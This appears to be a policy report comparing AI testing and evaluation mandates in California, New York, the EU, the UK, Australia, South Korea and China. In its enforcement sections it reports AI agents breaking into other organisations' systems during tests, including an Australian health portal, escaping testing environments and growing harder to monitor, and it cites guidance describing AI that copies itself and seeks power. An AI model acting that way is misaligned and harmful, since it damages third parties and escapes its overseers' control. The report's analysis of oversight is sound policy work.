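The RAISE Act probably did not require independent audits before Hochul amended it. If it did, her amendments removed a second important safeguard. The California committee wrote in its July analysis that the act required such audits, and called this arguably the most significant difference from SB 53, but it was most likely reading an earlier version of the bill. The committee also credited the act with whistleblower protections, which the Future of Privacy Forum counts among the things that SB 53 had and the New York bill lacked. The think tank lists audits among the duties that California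 dropped after SB 1047, so it is unlikely to have overlooked an audit requirement in New York, and it mentions none.

Fewer binding safety requirements disappeared than the more outspoken accounts on either side suggest. Those that did were SB 1047's duty to assess, shutdown requirement, release ban and yearly audits; the release ban in New York's bill; and SB 53's audits, which would not have started for five years.

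### The governors' reasons

Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 for singling out models by size and cost. That objection also applies to SB 53, which added a second size test, based on revenue. SB 53 left out the duty to assess, although Newsom had not specifically objected to that duty. When he signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", as the Future of Privacy Forum quotes him.

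Hochul took him up on that. She rewrote the RAISE Act because she wanted a "unified benchmark" with California. That reason fits the text fairly well, since the new definitions, the revenue threshold and the removal of the release ban all brought New York closer to SB 53. The main departures from California, the 72-hour deadline and the state office, look like concessions to the sponsors.

Uniformity is a good reason for states to use the same definitions and accept the same documents, but a weaker reason for one state to give up a safeguard the other lacks. Like the Illinois audits, a New York release ban would not have conflicted with anything in SB 53.

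## What became of the European Union's evaluation duty

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 with a duty to evaluate the most capable models, and that duty remains in the law, whereas California and New York dropped their strictest requirements before their laws took effect. But the Act describes the duty in only a few lines, so its effect depends on the experts who wrote the details and the officials who enforce them.

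### The duty in Article 55

Article 55 applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", in practice the companies that put the largest models on the European market, wherever they are based. Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the provision, includes the Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must come from a model's unusually powerful capabilities, be able to spread widely, and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because so many people use the model or because it could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so it is broader than "catastrophic risk" in the American state laws.

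According to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, the provider must "perform model evaluation" using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes "conducting and documenting" adversarial testing. The provider must also "assess and mitigate" systemic risks from developing, releasing or using the model, and "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

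A company that runs no evaluation breaks Article 55 even if its model turns out to be harmless, just as it would have broken SB 1047's duty to assess. Article 55 is looser than SB 1047 about what the provider must do after the evaluation. It requires the provider to mitigate risks but sets no limit on how much risk may remain, and it doesn't ban the release of a dangerous model.

It also leaves the choice of test open. The phrase "state of the art" stops a provider from relying on methods everyone else has abandoned, but few standardised protocols existed when the duty began to apply in August 2025. The Act's preamble says providers should evaluate a model particularly before its first release, and mentions both internal and independent external testing. A provider could reasonably read the Act as allowing its own staff to do all the testing.

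### How a voluntary code fills in a binding duty

Until European standards are ready, providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it must still evaluate its models and demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its Safety and Security Chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), covers testing. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chapter's chairs call the Code a "voluntary tool" and their chapter one way of complying with the Act. The Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The Code's two other chapters, on transparency and copyright,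 are for all providers of general-purpose models.

A company that signs the safety chapter first writes a framework that includes its criteria for acceptable risk. For each new model, it identifies the systemic risks, evaluates the model for them and compares the results with those criteria. It may go on to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It then gives the AI Office a report with the results and its reasons for going ahead. The company also agrees to allocate suitable resources to managing these risks.

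The Code therefore adds a stopping rule that Article 55 lacks. But each company writes the criteria that trigger the rule, so a careless company could choose criteria that almost no model would fail. The Code thus resembles California's requirement that companies follow their own plans, but under the Code the plan must include tests, and the AI Office can decide that it falls short of what the Act requires.

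SB 53 relies mainly on publication, whereas under the Code companies give the AI Office the full documents and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office therefore gets more information than Californian officials do, but outside researchers get less than they do under SB 53.

Companies that sign the Code get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways, according to AI Data Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance, and the AI Office can't fine a company for breaking the Code unless it finds a breach of the Act.

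| Question | Article 55 alone | Signatory of the safety chapter | Provider outside the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Providers of models with systemic risk | The same providers, if they sign | The same providers |
| What must they do? | Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing; assess and mitigate risks | Follow the Code's process, usually with external evaluators | Evaluate and mitigate by another method, and justify it |
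| Before what event? | The article doesn't say; the preamble stresses first release | Mainly release | As in Article 55 |
| By what standard? | The state of the art | The state of the art, and the company's own criteria for acceptable risk | The state of the art, as the Commission judges it |
| Checked by whom? | The AI Office | External evaluators and the AI Office | The AI Office |
| With what consequence? | Fines; possible limits on the model's availability | The same, plus a promise not to proceed if the company finds the risk unacceptable | The same as under Article 55 |

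### What changed between the drafts and the final code

The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025 (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #26*, 2025).

The provision on external evaluators would have been the easiest one to cut, because Article 55 doesn't mention them, but it survived with a narrower scope. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have had companies "commit to obtaining" independent external assessments of systemic risk before release, including model evaluations, unless the model was sufficiently safe. The final text requires them to "ensure" that independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations. "Ensure" is at least as strong as "commit to obtaining", but the requirement no longer covers the rest of the risk assessment. An outsider who only evaluates the model mainly reports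 what it can do and leaves the company to judge whether that is acceptable, while one who assesses the whole risk can say that the company's safeguards are inadequate.

The final text allows two exceptions, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company doesn't need external evaluators if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that has been shown to comply with the Code, or if it can't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator.

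The first exception is reasonable for minor updates. If a company has its flagship model externally evaluated and two months later releases a smaller, cheaper version that does no better on any relevant benchmark, a second full evaluation would probably find little. The exception shouldn't cover a new flagship that is clearly more capable, because the two models would no longer perform comparably. The exception is risky when a new model gets similar scores but behaves differently when it works on its own for hours, since benchmarks of what a model knows could easily miss that difference.

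The second exception depends on how many evaluators qualify. If the AI Office sets strict requirements for expertise and independence, few organisations will meet them, and more companies will be able to say truthfully that they couldn't find a qualified evaluator. Evaluators will be easy to find if the requirements are loose, but their evaluations will be worth less. A company that uses this exception must at least allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

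The drafters also dropped key performance indicators (KPIs), which would have set measurable targets for each commitment. They left KPIs out of the March draft, wrote that readers should not expect them in the final text, and said they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. This fits the critics' account of dilution well, since a duty to report replaced a measurable standard. But a bad indicator can do harm. For example, if the Code had counted adversarial tests, companies could have met the target by running many easy ones.

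The number of safety commitments fell from 16 in March to 10 in July, but much of the drop came from merging commitments or moving them elsewhere. The provision on external evaluators moved to an appendix that still binds signatories.

The list of risks also became shorter. The November 2024 draft named six: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; the automation of AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The final Code requires every signatory to assess four, and no longer lists discrimination or the automation of AI research as separate categories. Companies must still consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including these two, but they have more freedom to conclude that neither needs a full assessment.

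The Act still covers more than the Code's list. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* listed the same four risks and added "threats to fundamental rights". Automated AI research has also returned to the agenda. The AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on it in November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

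The Code is weakest on timing. A signatory must give the AI Office its report on a model by the time it releases the model, and may take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report first. The Code sets no waiting period in which officials could read the report and object, so a regulator may first see the evidence on the day the public gets the model. Even the voluntary American framework of June 2026 provides for a review period of up to 30 days.

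The Code has stricter incident-reporting rules than California's law. It generally gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, whether or not anyone is hurt.

### What companies asked for, and who signed

Companies had plenty of opportunities to influence the text. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* invited comments through a survey, working group meetings, and workshops where model providers met with the drafters. Researchers and civil society groups could use only the survey and working group meetings.

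The European branch of CCIA, the trade group that wants a single American rulebook, objected to the external risk assessments in the March draft. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to pause the Act's main obligations, including those for general-purpose models, for two years.

Industry won neither the pause for models nor an end to external evaluation. But the Code became easier for companies to comply with, because it gave outside evaluators a narrower scope, listed fewer risks and left out KPIs. These changes suited industry, but as with Hochul's revision of the RAISE Act, that doesn't prove lobbying caused them. The drafters may have dropped KPIs because nobody knew what to measure, and it would be hard to write a good test for large-scale discrimination by a general-purpose model whose uses nobody can list in advance.

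Most leading Western developers signed. Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, IBM and Cohere are among the signatories listed in notes by AI for Less Suffering, a website that quotes the Commission's page. Amazon and Anthropic also signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Its choice suggests that a company can find the evaluation commitments easier to accept than the copyright ones.

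Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the scope of the Act. He had a plausible case on external evaluators, because the wording of Article 55 doesn't require them.

The AI Office now seems to disagree. In October 2026 the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* described involving external evaluators as a key element of managing systemic risk, "as set out in Article 55(1)(b)" and specified in the Code. That clause only requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. If the AI Office's reading stands, a company that hasn't signed the Code will also need outside evaluators or a very good substitute, and a provision from the voluntary Code will have become part of the binding duty. A company could challenge this reading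 in court.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 applied for a year before anyone could enforce it. During that year the AI Office helped companies implement the rules and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). Mätzler, whose law firm represents providers, calls the approach "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply, though this matters less as newer models replace them.

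Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, while the maximum in California is $1 million per violation. In serious cases, the Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU.

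The AI Office can now run its own evaluations of a model, which avoids a weakness of the American disclosure laws. A provider that obstructs such an evaluation risks the same 3% fine, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month, on 24 August according to Mätzler and 29 August according to Mondaq. One set asked about safety and security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and the other about copyright and summaries of training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the safety questions went to about 10 companies with the most advanced models and the copyright questions to about 20. Mondaq gives more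 than 30 for the copyright requests alone. A report by the news agency dpa, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), gives more than 30 companies as the total, which fits Virkkunen's figures better, so Mondaq may have applied the total to the copyright group.

Accounts also differ on how binding the requests were. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company needn't answer a "simple" request about some AI systems. But these requests concerned general-purpose models, which a different article covers, and Mondaq says a provider can be fined for ignoring one. Virkkunen likewise told dpa that the requests were binding.

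Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Commission also sent companies guidance on conducting an external evaluation because, she said, the models had become so advanced that they were increasingly hard to assess. She worried that competition was pushing companies to release products they hadn't tested enough.

The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed the incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin's outlet hadn't verified the report. If it is right, the regulator's legal power let it insist on more than the companies had chosen to disclose.

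By late November the Commission had asked the two companies for further details. Uuk reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

All the enforcement steps made public by early December 2026 were requests for information. The AI Office had announced no fine, no corrective order and no evaluation of its own under the Act. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, so this is weak evidence of whether the Office will use its stronger powers.

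Some supporters of the Act are impatient for enforcement. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and other groups asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The groups also noted that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers report about themselves, and asked for more capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. A €600 million fine will do little to deter a company if the regulator can't tell that its evaluation was poor.

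The Commission has started to build that capacity. It is setting up secure environments where it can test models itself and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which draws on the German technology site Heise. Mätzler adds that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

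It is also working out who counts as a qualified external evaluator. In July 2026, experts from 19 organisations discussed its proposal to score evaluators on their skills and independence from the companies they assess. Those scores will affect how often companies can use the Code's second exception.

The extent of evaluators' access is less settled. The Code calls for adequate access, which can include versions of a model with fewer safeguards, but access that is adequate for a one-off test may not be enough to show how a company uses a model internally. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, from November 2026, announced a workshop for January 2027 on "embedded" evaluators, independent experts who get "employee-like access" to a company's models, systems, staff and documents over a long period. The questions for discussion include whether they should see training data and records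 of internal use, how often they should be present, and when a company may delay or black out their findings. Embedded access is still only under discussion, so the Act does not require any provider to grant it.

### Whether the duty covers accidents during testing

The incidents of summer 2026 exposed a possible gap in the Act, which mostly exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Constantin describes lawyers who say this exemption covers the companies' tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also asks whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

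The lawyers' reading is more natural if a company was testing an unreleased model. The law, which governs what companies sell, would then not regulate how safely they test it beforehand. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", and an agent that breaks into another company's computers has reached the real world. But that phrase was written for planned trials outside the laboratory, so it fits an escape awkwardly.

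The Commission has a better argument in Article 55 itself, which requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its release and use. If testing and development always fell outside the Act, the word "development" would have very little effect. The counterargument is that a company has to assess development risks only for a model it eventually releases. On that reading, officials could examine a failed test afterwards but couldn't have required precautions at the time.

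The dispute also affects how early the AI Office can act. Stan (2026) says in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. If the exemption is as broad as the lawyers say, a company could resist evaluation until the model reaches the market. SB 1047 would have avoided much of this problem because it required precautions before training began and an assessment before most internal use.

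Companies that signed the Code have a weaker claim to the exemption because they promised to keep developing a model only while they found its risks acceptable. The Commission can use that promise against them when it judges their risk management, even if a court later reads the Act more narrowly.

### The Omnibus delay of high-risk duties

The EU began enforcing a developer's duty to evaluate a frontier model for something like help with biological weapons on schedule. Headlines about a delay to the EU's AI rules can give the impression that this duty was postponed too, but the delay applies to a separate part of the Act, on "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. Providers of these systems must assess whether they meet the Act's requirements before selling them. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed that part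 in July 2026.

The rules for most high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, move from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Measured against the six questions, the delay leaves the basic duty to assess these systems in place and changes when it starts. Until then, there is no penalty for skipping the assessment. This loss of protection is temporary, but it would become more serious if legislators postponed the rules again. The package also added a ban, effective December 2026, on AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

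The Commission justified the delay partly by saying that the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready. Article 55 had much the same problem, because it refers to "standardised protocols" that hardly existed. But frontier developers could use the Code in the meantime, so the EU had less reason to postpone their evaluation duty.

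## Where planned mandates became guidance, and where they did not

In 2024, Britain and Australia planned binding rules for AI developers, but neither had any by the end of 2025. South Korea enacted safety duties for the most powerful models, but it suspended the fines and said no existing model met the law's definition. China makes companies test chatbots before launch, mainly for political and other forbidden content.

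### The United Kingdom

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*, the promise was a single line in the King's Speech, which sets out the laws a government plans to introduce.

The planned bill would have made a voluntary agreement legally binding (Jackson, 2025, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*). In November 2023, nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had agreed to let governments evaluate their frontier models before release. Ministers never published the bill's text, so it is unclear whether a bad result would have stopped a release.

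The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in November 2024 that he would legislate within a year. When a member of Parliament asked for a timetable in January 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government doesn't speculate about future legislation. He explained the general approach the next month, writing in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that regulators should deal with the "vast majority" of AI systems at the point of use.

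This is a sensible way to regulate most AI. A financial regulator, for example, can check how a bank uses a model to decide on loans. But no such regulator supervises someone who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen, and the 2024 promise was about the few models that might give useful help. Narayan's answer explains why Britain has no general AI law, but not what happened to the promised narrow law.

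In another explanation, which Jackson repeats, anonymous Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers delayed the bill to please the Trump administration. In Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, former cabinet minister Darren Jones said he thought Britain wanted to stay aligned with Washington partly because the UK's AI Security Institute has special access to American models.

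That access is valuable. Westminster Brief reports that a minister told the House of Lords the institute had run more than 30 tests of frontier models in a couple of months, checking for dangers such as deception and self-replication. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, the Associated Press report in WSOC-TV, says the institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. In August 2026 Narayan said that Britain could see almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, and that ministers would consider regulation if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public, according to International Business Times UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

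But the institute depends on the American government as well as the companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from seeing new frontier models. By 12 October the institute was testing again, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was among the models it examined. A British testing law alone would not have solved this problem, because Britain couldn't make Washington allow the tests, though it could stop a company from selling an untested model.

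In September 2026 the UK still had no government bill, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported no movement under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers declined to support a backbencher's bill to ban superintelligent AI but were "exploring" narrower measures. Officials had also threatened developers with legislation to ensure transparency, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Such a law would probably impose a disclosure duty, which is less than the government planned in 2024.

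Two parliamentary committees want much more. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed out in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that British regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block a release. In November, the Commons business committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Developers had assured the committee that they wouldn't release unsafe models, but it found that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists ten weaknesses the committee identified, including the lack of mandatory, independently scrutinised assessments before companies deploy high-risk systems. The committee wants a new regulator with the power to pause risky training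 and prohibit a release.

Burnham told MPs on 30 November that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He called for international agreement on four guardrails, including checks by independent experts on how developers manage risks. But 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes the institute's evaluations as an offer to companies. It mentions only one bill, on cyber security, which would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, had complained that any new duty to report AI incidents might fall on the victims instead of the AI companies. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, she summed up that month's measures as "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

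### Australia

In 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including testing. Its paper discussed several ways to put them into law, including a new AI Act. The consultation drew over 300 responses, and industry argued that the guardrails could hold back productivity and innovation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

The Australian government decided not to proceed with mandatory AI guardrails "at this time" and released a National AI Plan in December 2025. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) explain in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released* that the government's official reason was that existing law was good enough and small changes could deal with particular harms. Johnson (2025) wrote in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* that the government had given business what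 it wanted. IAPP reported that a new AI Safety Institute would monitor and test AI under the plan. Companies would therefore not be required to test their AI, though a government institute could choose to test it.

This policy lasted seven months, until Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced in July 2026 that Australia would legislate national AI standards, with a bill expected in early 2027. Kimberlee Weatherall, who had helped write the criticism of the National AI Plan, wasn't surprised. "It's clear that merely aspiration and voluntary standards aren't doing a lot," she said in Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot*.

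On 18 June, one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics and took information from it. OpenAI told the government only in September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The breach therefore can't explain the reversal, which Albanese announced in July. But it may well explain why the plan, which at first mostly concerned data centres and copyright, came to include strict safety duties. Ministers announced those duties on 10 November, the same day they published the recommendations of a review of the breach.

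Under the November plan, every frontier AI company that operates in Australia would have to manage serious risks, keep security controls in place throughout development, publish a safety framework and report incidents quickly. It would also have to "allow independent evaluation" of its models. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is no draft law, no threshold for which companies count as frontier developers, and no start date. A new regulator would impose "significant penalties", but the government hasn't given amounts.

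A duty to allow an evaluation is weaker than a duty to have one. The AI Safety Institute would do the evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. If it had enough staff to test five models a year and companies released twenty (both numbers are invented), fifteen could lawfully be released without an outside test, as long as their developers hadn't refused one. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified testers would come from.

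A parliamentary committee has since filled in some of the details in a final report with 46 recommendations, which don't bind the government. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) says the report proposes embedded evaluators for frontier laboratories, an idea also under discussion in the EU. A laboratory that trains its models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. This is practical because the leading laboratories are mostly American and Chinese, but it would make Australia's requirement depend on how well other countries test.

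### South Korea

South Korea did pass a law that requires AI developers to assess risks as well as disclose information. The AI Basic Act, which the legislature approved in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026, and Article 32 requires safety measures for "high-performance" AI. A draft notice from the Ministry of Science and ICT sets the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, the same as in California and New York, and adds risk-based criteria. According to Baker Botts, developers of covered systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, manage incidents, and submit the results.

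Korean officials called these safety duties a world first, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The claim is true only if it excludes the EU, whose evaluation duty had applied since August 2025.

The Korean duty may not apply to anyone so far. In January the government believed that no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria, even though the three models that CSIS counted above 10²⁶ operations were already on the market. Either the ministry relied on different estimates or its extra risk criteria excluded them. If the risk criteria excluded them, the Korean rule is considerably narrower than the American one, even though both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

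Enforcement is also light. If a developer skipped its risk assessment, the ministry would have to investigate and then order the company to correct the problem. The company could be fined only if it ignored the order, and the fine would be at most 30 million won (about $20,300). The law firm Cooley (2026) adds that companies can be fined for refusing an inspection or failing to appoint a representative in Korea, but neither fine is a penalty for the missing assessment itself. These sums are very small for a company that can afford to train a frontier model, so the order matters more than the fine.

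The ministry is deferring investigations and fines for at least the first year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life, according to the US International Trade Administration. During that time, the process will rarely get past the first step. Officials say they want to reduce the initial burden on businesses and give them time to prepare, and they may extend the period.

During the consultation on the Act's implementing decree, some respondents asked the ministry to suspend the duties themselves, but it refused (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). However, a critical article published by IAPP quotes ministry documents that describe the grace period as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", and argues that the decree neutralised the Act by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. This is probably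 the best example among the four countries of dilution after enactment, although companies still have a legal duty that the ministry can start to enforce without new legislation.

In November 2026, critics were still complaining that it was unclear who owed which duties (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Ten days earlier, the presidential AI strategy committee had decided that Korea should amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Those amendments could clarify the safety duty or weaken it further.

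### China

China has the clearest compulsory test of the four. Before a company offers the public a generative AI service, it must carry out a security assessment and file with the cyberspace regulator. According to 24.KG's *Китай ужесточил регулирование искусственного интеллекта*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the company must check that at least 96% of its training data counts as safe and that its chatbot refuses at least 95% of sensitive test questions. Unsafe material includes content about subverting state power, violence, discrimination and the unlawful use of people's images. Alibaba and DeepSeek helped prepare these rules.

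The companies do the testing and report to officials. For example, under a December 2025 draft of separate rules for human-like chatbots, a provider assesses its own service and sends a report to the provincial regulator at launch, after major technical changes, and when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Baker Botts' *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (2026).

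So a government can write a test with a pass mark when it wants to prevent something easy to count. The same kind of test would work poorly for catastrophic risk. If a test had 1,000 questions that a chatbot should refuse, for example, the chatbot could answer 50 and still pass. A censor may tolerate that, but one complete answer about a biological weapon could be too many. Counting refusals also doesn't measure what the model could do if it stopped refusing. This matters especially in China, where leading developers promote open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

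Chinese officials take catastrophic risks seriously, but they have mostly addressed them in guidance. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, covers the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control*, it also describes an AI system that suddenly becomes much more intelligent, then acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. The framework was never a mandate, so it isn't an example of dilution. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, stress that it isn't binding, though they think it may preview future standards.

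China's binding rules may be starting to catch up. In May 2026, three government bodies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. It requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Standard. China is also drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. If that standard includes tests for escape from human control, China will have a testing duty for at least one catastrophic risk.

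Another draft, from October, would restrict exports of some very large or highly ranked models, partly to keep AI "under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The draft exempts open-source technology.

### What four countries can and cannot show

| Country | Promised or planned | Adopted | Official reason | Early December 2026 |
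|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A law for the most powerful models | Voluntary testing by a state institute | Most AI should face regulation at the point of use | No frontier bill; an offer of testing |
| Australia | Ten mandatory guardrails | Existing law and voluntary standards | Existing law was sufficient | Mandatory duties planned; no draft law |
| South Korea | Safety duties for high-performance AI | The duties, with fines suspended | Companies need time to prepare | In force; fines suspended until at least January 2027 |
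| China | State control of public AI services | A compulsory assessment with pass marks | AI brings new risks as well as opportunities | In force, mostly for content; agent standard in preparation |

Planned testing mandates don't always become guidance. China's content test shows that compulsory testing before release can survive in law, and Australia shows that a government can return to a mandate it dropped. But these four countries are well-known cases with prominent plans or laws, not a random sample, so they can't show what share of testing proposals end as guidance.

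The classification also depends on the date. In December 2025 Australia seemed to have replaced a planned mandate with guidance, but a year later it seems to have delayed the mandate instead. Parliament could still reject or weaken the new plan, which would make the first description right. Britain is hard to classify because its government never published a rule to compare with a later version.

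The cases are also not independent. British ministers had reasons to pay attention to American policy, Korean officials said that international standards would influence how long their grace period lasts, and Britain and Australia both reacted to the same series of AI break-ins in 2026. If American policy affected several of these governments, the four similar outcomes would be weaker evidence of a general tendency than they seem.

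The countries also differ in bargaining power. China regulates developers based in China and can keep their products out of a huge home market. Australia mostly has to regulate American companies, which could decide not to serve such a small market. This could account for some of the difference in strictness even if lobbying were equally intense everywhere.

A better study would track every government that formally proposed a testing duty, each for the same number of years after its proposal. Over the next few years, it could follow the more than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, that support the Finnish-led declaration of 2026, which calls for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. Canada would be more informative than Germany or Ireland, which are already under the EU's evaluation duty.

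## Whether a duty to publish makes companies test

If a duty to publish leads companies to test as much as a duty to test would, California and New York gave up little when they dropped the stricter clauses from their bills. By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months. There had been one prominent accusation of breach and a state lawsuit over unsafe testing, but there was no good data yet. Researchers have studied disclosure rules for restaurants, factories and water companies for much longer.

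### How a published promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 turns a company's own plan into a legal duty in four steps, most of which the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes:

1. A large frontier developer writes a framework that explains how it judges whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does to reduce that risk.
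2. It publishes the framework on its website and reviews it at least once a year.
3. It follows the framework. With each new or substantially modified model, it publishes a report that summarizes its assessments and their results.
4. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Members of the public can't sue under these provisions.

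Suppose a company's policy promised a test for biological weapons risks before every release, and the company skipped one. In 2025, it would mainly have risked bad publicity, but in 2026 it would be breaking the law if the promise was in its SB 53 framework, even if the model was harmless.

But SB 53 doesn't require the company to promise that test. It never requires due care either, although according to the findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

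Developers also keep some flexibility after they publish. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could drop a test, release a model and explain the change afterwards. It can redact details to protect trade secrets or security. The ban on false statements exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which the California Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis lists as a late amendment. But good faith does not excuse a developer that departs from its framework.

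### Two developers and their promises

Take two invented companies, both covered by the law.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| What it promises | Ten specified tests before each release, including a trial with untrained people and a repeat by an outside laboratory | "Appropriate" assessments of biological and cyber risk |
| What it does | Runs nine and skips the tenth to meet a release date | Has two employees question the model for an afternoon each |
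| Has it followed its framework? | No | Almost certainly |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | None |

Company A has tested its model far more thoroughly, but only A has broken the law.

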